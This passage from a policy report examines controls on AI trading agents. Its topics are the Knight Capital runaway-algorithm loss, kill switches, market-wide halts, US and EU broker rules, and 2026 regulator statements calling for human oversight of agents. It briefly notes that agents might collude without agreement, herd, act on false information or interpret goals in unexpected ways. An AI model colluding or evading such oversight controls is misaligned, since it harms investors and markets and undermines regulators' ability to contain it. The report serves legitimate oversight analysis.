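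When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, a function that split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the order was filled. A change in 2005 had disconnected the code that counted the filled shares, so Power Peg kept sending orders. Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

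Several controls could have reduced the loss:

- **Warnings.** Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- **Hard limits.** The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. On average, the positions grew by about $148 million a minute, so a working limit would have taken effect in about a second.
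- **A kill switch.** Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.
- **Exchange pauses.** These depend on large price moves, and the price moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 shares.

Even a much looser hard limit would have helped. At the average rate, Knight would have reached a $200 million position limit in about 80 seconds. If its loss had also been about 7% of the position then, as it was at the end, it would have lost about $14 million.

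A single language-model agent that decides every four minutes would make only 11 decisions in 45 minutes, so it is unlikely to repeat Knight's error. A reinforcement-learning trader or a program written by a language model could. A kill switch for either needs an automatic trigger. It also doesn't undo trades already made, and Knight still had to close billions of dollars' worth of positions after the orders stopped.

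A retail broker could use a kill switch to cut off all its customers' agents at once, if it could identify them. Robinhood's separate agentic accounts make them easy to identify. But if a customer gives an agent the password to an ordinary account, the agent's orders may look like the customer's own. An AI company could also shut down a model, which would stop the agents that depend on it at every broker but leave any leveraged positions unattended. The FSB describes a system that instead passes control from the agent to a person in stages.

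### Pauses for one share and for the whole market

Exchange pauses apply to everyone trading a share, including people and agents at other firms, and they don't require anyone to know why the price moved. But they may not trigger when the price falls gradually, as happened after the fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

The last layer of control halts trading across the whole market. In the US, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% pause took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. These halts help in a general panic, but a small company's shares could lose all their value without noticeably moving the index. They also don't cover crypto, which trades around the clock on venues in many countries.

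In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide guardrail for faulty AI models, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch. The Bank of England is exploring the idea with simulations but has not proposed a rule. A version that stopped only AI agents would require exchanges to identify which orders came from them.

### The cost of a badly timed halt

A trading halt can make a panic worse, as China found in January 2016. Its new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index hit both limits on the rule's first day. Three days later, the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four days.

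One likely reason is that investors rushed to sell before the rule closed the market, which is called the *magnet effect*. Only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure, so after the first halt investors knew they might soon be unable to sell. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the rule probably sped up the falls rather than causing them.

Owners who trade with borrowed money can lose heavily during a trading halt because they cannot sell. Suppose an agent holds $5,000 of shares, bought with $4,000 of borrowed money and $1,000 of the owner's, and trading stops after the shares fall 5%. The owner has lost $250 of the $1,000. If the shares reopen 12% below their starting price, the loss is $600.

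Stopping only the agents carries a different risk, because some of them may be buying. In the earlier example of forced selling, each 1% fall caused a further 0.4% fall, so an initial 2% fall grew to 3.3%. If agents supplied 30% of the buy orders and none of the forced selling, stopping them would make the same sales move the price about 43% further, and the 2% fall would grow to 4.7%. Stopping them would help if they were doing most of the selling, so a regulator would have to determine within minutes which side of the market they were on.

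### What the law already requires

The main US safeguard is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or that let customers do so through their connection. These brokers must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders whose price or size suggests an error, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

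The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with a narrow exception for some customers that are brokers themselves. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

The EU's main rules are in Article 17 of its markets directive, MiFID II. They cover investment firms whose computers make decisions such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. That description fits both language-model agents and fixed-rule algorithms. Firms must test their systems, set limits on their orders and notify their regulator that they trade this way.

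More detailed EU rules require a kill switch and alerts within five seconds of a problem. A firm's software must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated trades and keep it off until a staff member turns it back on. That control might well have stopped Power Peg. Firms that trade on an EU exchange must label algorithm-generated orders and identify the algorithm, so labelling agents' orders would not be completely new.

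EU law also covers unintended manipulation better than US law does. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, which specifically mentions algorithmic trading, orders that send false or misleading signals about a share can count as manipulation because of their effect. Regulators can impose fines without proving intent, although criminal cases generally require such proof. US fraud cases usually require proof of intent or recklessness. An owner might be reckless for ignoring repeated warnings about an agent, but probably not if they knew nothing about the problem.

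None of this reaches collusion that involves no agreement, because such traders may send no misleading signals.

### Who is responsible for a customer's agent?

When a retail customer connects an outside agent, the customer, the broker and the AI company all take part in the trade, but existing duties fall almost entirely on the broker. The customer will still usually bear the loss if the agent misreads a filing and loses $1,000. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026) reports that under Robinhood's terms, users "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents", and suggests that this includes responsibility for any legal violations.

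Such terms mainly settle whether the customer or the broker pays. They don't bind regulators or prosecutors, and US securities law voids contract terms that waive a broker's statutory duties. Which duties apply is less clear. A broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade, but if an outside agent chose the trade, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. That argument seems weaker for the agents that Robinhood added to its app in September, since Robinhood chose which models to offer.

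The Market Access Rule still applies to the firm whose connection carries the order to an exchange, which may not be the broker whose app the customer uses. But the rule is mostly meant to prevent mistaken orders and orders the customer can't pay for. An agent could put all of a customer's savings into one bad investment and still pass every check the rule requires.

The Market Access Rule covers brokers and Article 17 covers investment firms, so neither requires an ordinary customer to test an agent or install a kill switch. Fraud and manipulation laws do apply to customers.

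AI companies have the fewest duties. In the US, a business generally counts as an investment adviser if it is paid to advise others about securities. According to LexBlog, it is an open question whether an autonomous system that recommends or makes trades for a retail user is giving investment advice in this sense. The seller of a ready-made stock-picking agent would have trouble denying that the agent gives such advice, while the maker of a general-purpose model could say that it sells software and that the customer decided to trade with it. By contrast, US brokers' employees who are mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms have had to register and pass an exam since 2017.

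An agent that trades from its own crypto wallet may have no broker. In that case, the only hard limits are those set by the wallet's software or the trading venue.

### What regulators did in 2026

Breeden's speech on 30 June was the clearest sign that a major regulator might change its approach. The Bank of England had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient, according to CNA. Breeden said those frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent did. She argued that regulators need to know both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour.

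She also suggested that agents' goals could include public policy objectives such as stability. This would be hard to achieve with voluntary measures, because an agent that kept buying in a crash to help stabilise the market might lose its owner's money, and the owner could switch to an agent that wouldn't keep buying.

The head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had made a similar argument a week earlier, saying that some areas would still need detailed rules but that in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore" (quoted in Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*).

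In its June draft, the FSB recommended that firms give each agent an identifier, record its transactions, and define which actions require approval. It found little evidence that firms were using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. The final version, published on 15 October, was stricter about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for agents to seek approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that they may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

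A firm can't rely on a single test before launch, because an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to the final guidance quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and it is addressed to financial institutions, which leaves out retail customers and most AI companies.

In the US, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC 13 questions on 23 June. They asked whether the SEC had approved agentic trading before brokers launched it and whether the agency required limits on funding, positions and order sizes. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, when an AI developer must register, and what liability the developer bears. Other questions were whether the SEC had studied herding and the risk of agents acting on false information,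 and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July, but as members of the minority party they couldn't compel a reply. The blog elmerdata.ai reported finding no public reply as of 13 August. Foster and Sherman had also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology, which the agency had withdrawn in 2025.

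The SEC's later steps did not settle the lawmakers' questions:

- On 19 October, Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, reported a warning from the head of the SEC's investment management division that guidance might come too late.
- On 23 October, the agency said its examiners would check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties and matches what they tell investors. The legal standards have not changed, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026).
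- On 9 November, the agency was due to hold a public meeting about machine-readable data and "Super Intelligence", the term it now uses for AI. The announcement by the SEC (2026) does not mention trading agents.

Another SEC plan could matter more for harm that is visible only across many agents. The agency is considering replacing the consolidated audit trail, a database of orders and trades across US markets, with its own direct oversight of trading, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*. Either system could help investigators find agents that trade alike if investigators also knew which orders came from agents.

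The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and many prediction-market contracts, has been more open to new rules. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in May that it might regulate how exchanges and other firms it oversees use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). He has also indicated that AI used for trading or financial advice will need guardrails (*AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*). By October, he was asking more specific questions about registration, liability and how to identify agents. However, none of these US or UK steps produced a binding rule for trading agents.

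### Are new rules necessary?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue that the law should regulate what a trader does, whatever software it uses. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, took this position in its response to the FSB's draft (GFMA, 2026). The SEC wrote the Market Access Rule, for example, long before language models could trade, yet its limits apply to an agent's orders. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, but Knight had not complied with it, so a second rule might have made no difference.

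Rules written for AI can also become outdated or easy to avoid. The FSB abandoned its "synthetic employees" advice after four months. If a law applied only to agents that trade without approval, a broker might avoid it by adding an approval button that customers press without reading what they are approving.

In 2015, the CFTC proposed specific rules that would have required some firms using automated trading to register and keep their source code available to the agency. Trading firms objected strongly, partly because the code was valuable and secret. In 2020, the CFTC withdrew the plan and adopted three broad principles that require exchanges to prevent and manage disruptions from electronic trading.

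The case for new rules is that the old ones assume a regulated firm runs the trading. When a customer uses an agent, three parties share that role, and two of them have few duties. Existing limits also apply to each customer or firm separately. If 10,000 agents each order $1,700 of the same small company's shares, every order can be within its limit, but together they would be trying to buy $17 million of a stock that might trade only $5 million a day.

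The existing rules look adequate for a faulty agent inside a trading firm, if firms follow them. The strongest case for change is for two fairly narrow additions. Brokers could label agents' orders, and they could enforce hard limits on outside agents even when they don't supervise the agents' decisions. Neither would require regulators to understand how a model works. Labels would help investigators look for collusion, though they would not prove it.

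Requiring AI companies to register is harder to justify. A broad rule could classify the maker of any chatbot as an investment adviser whenever a user asked about a share. It might also push some customers towards open-weight models running on their own computers, where the developer can't see the trades or stop them.
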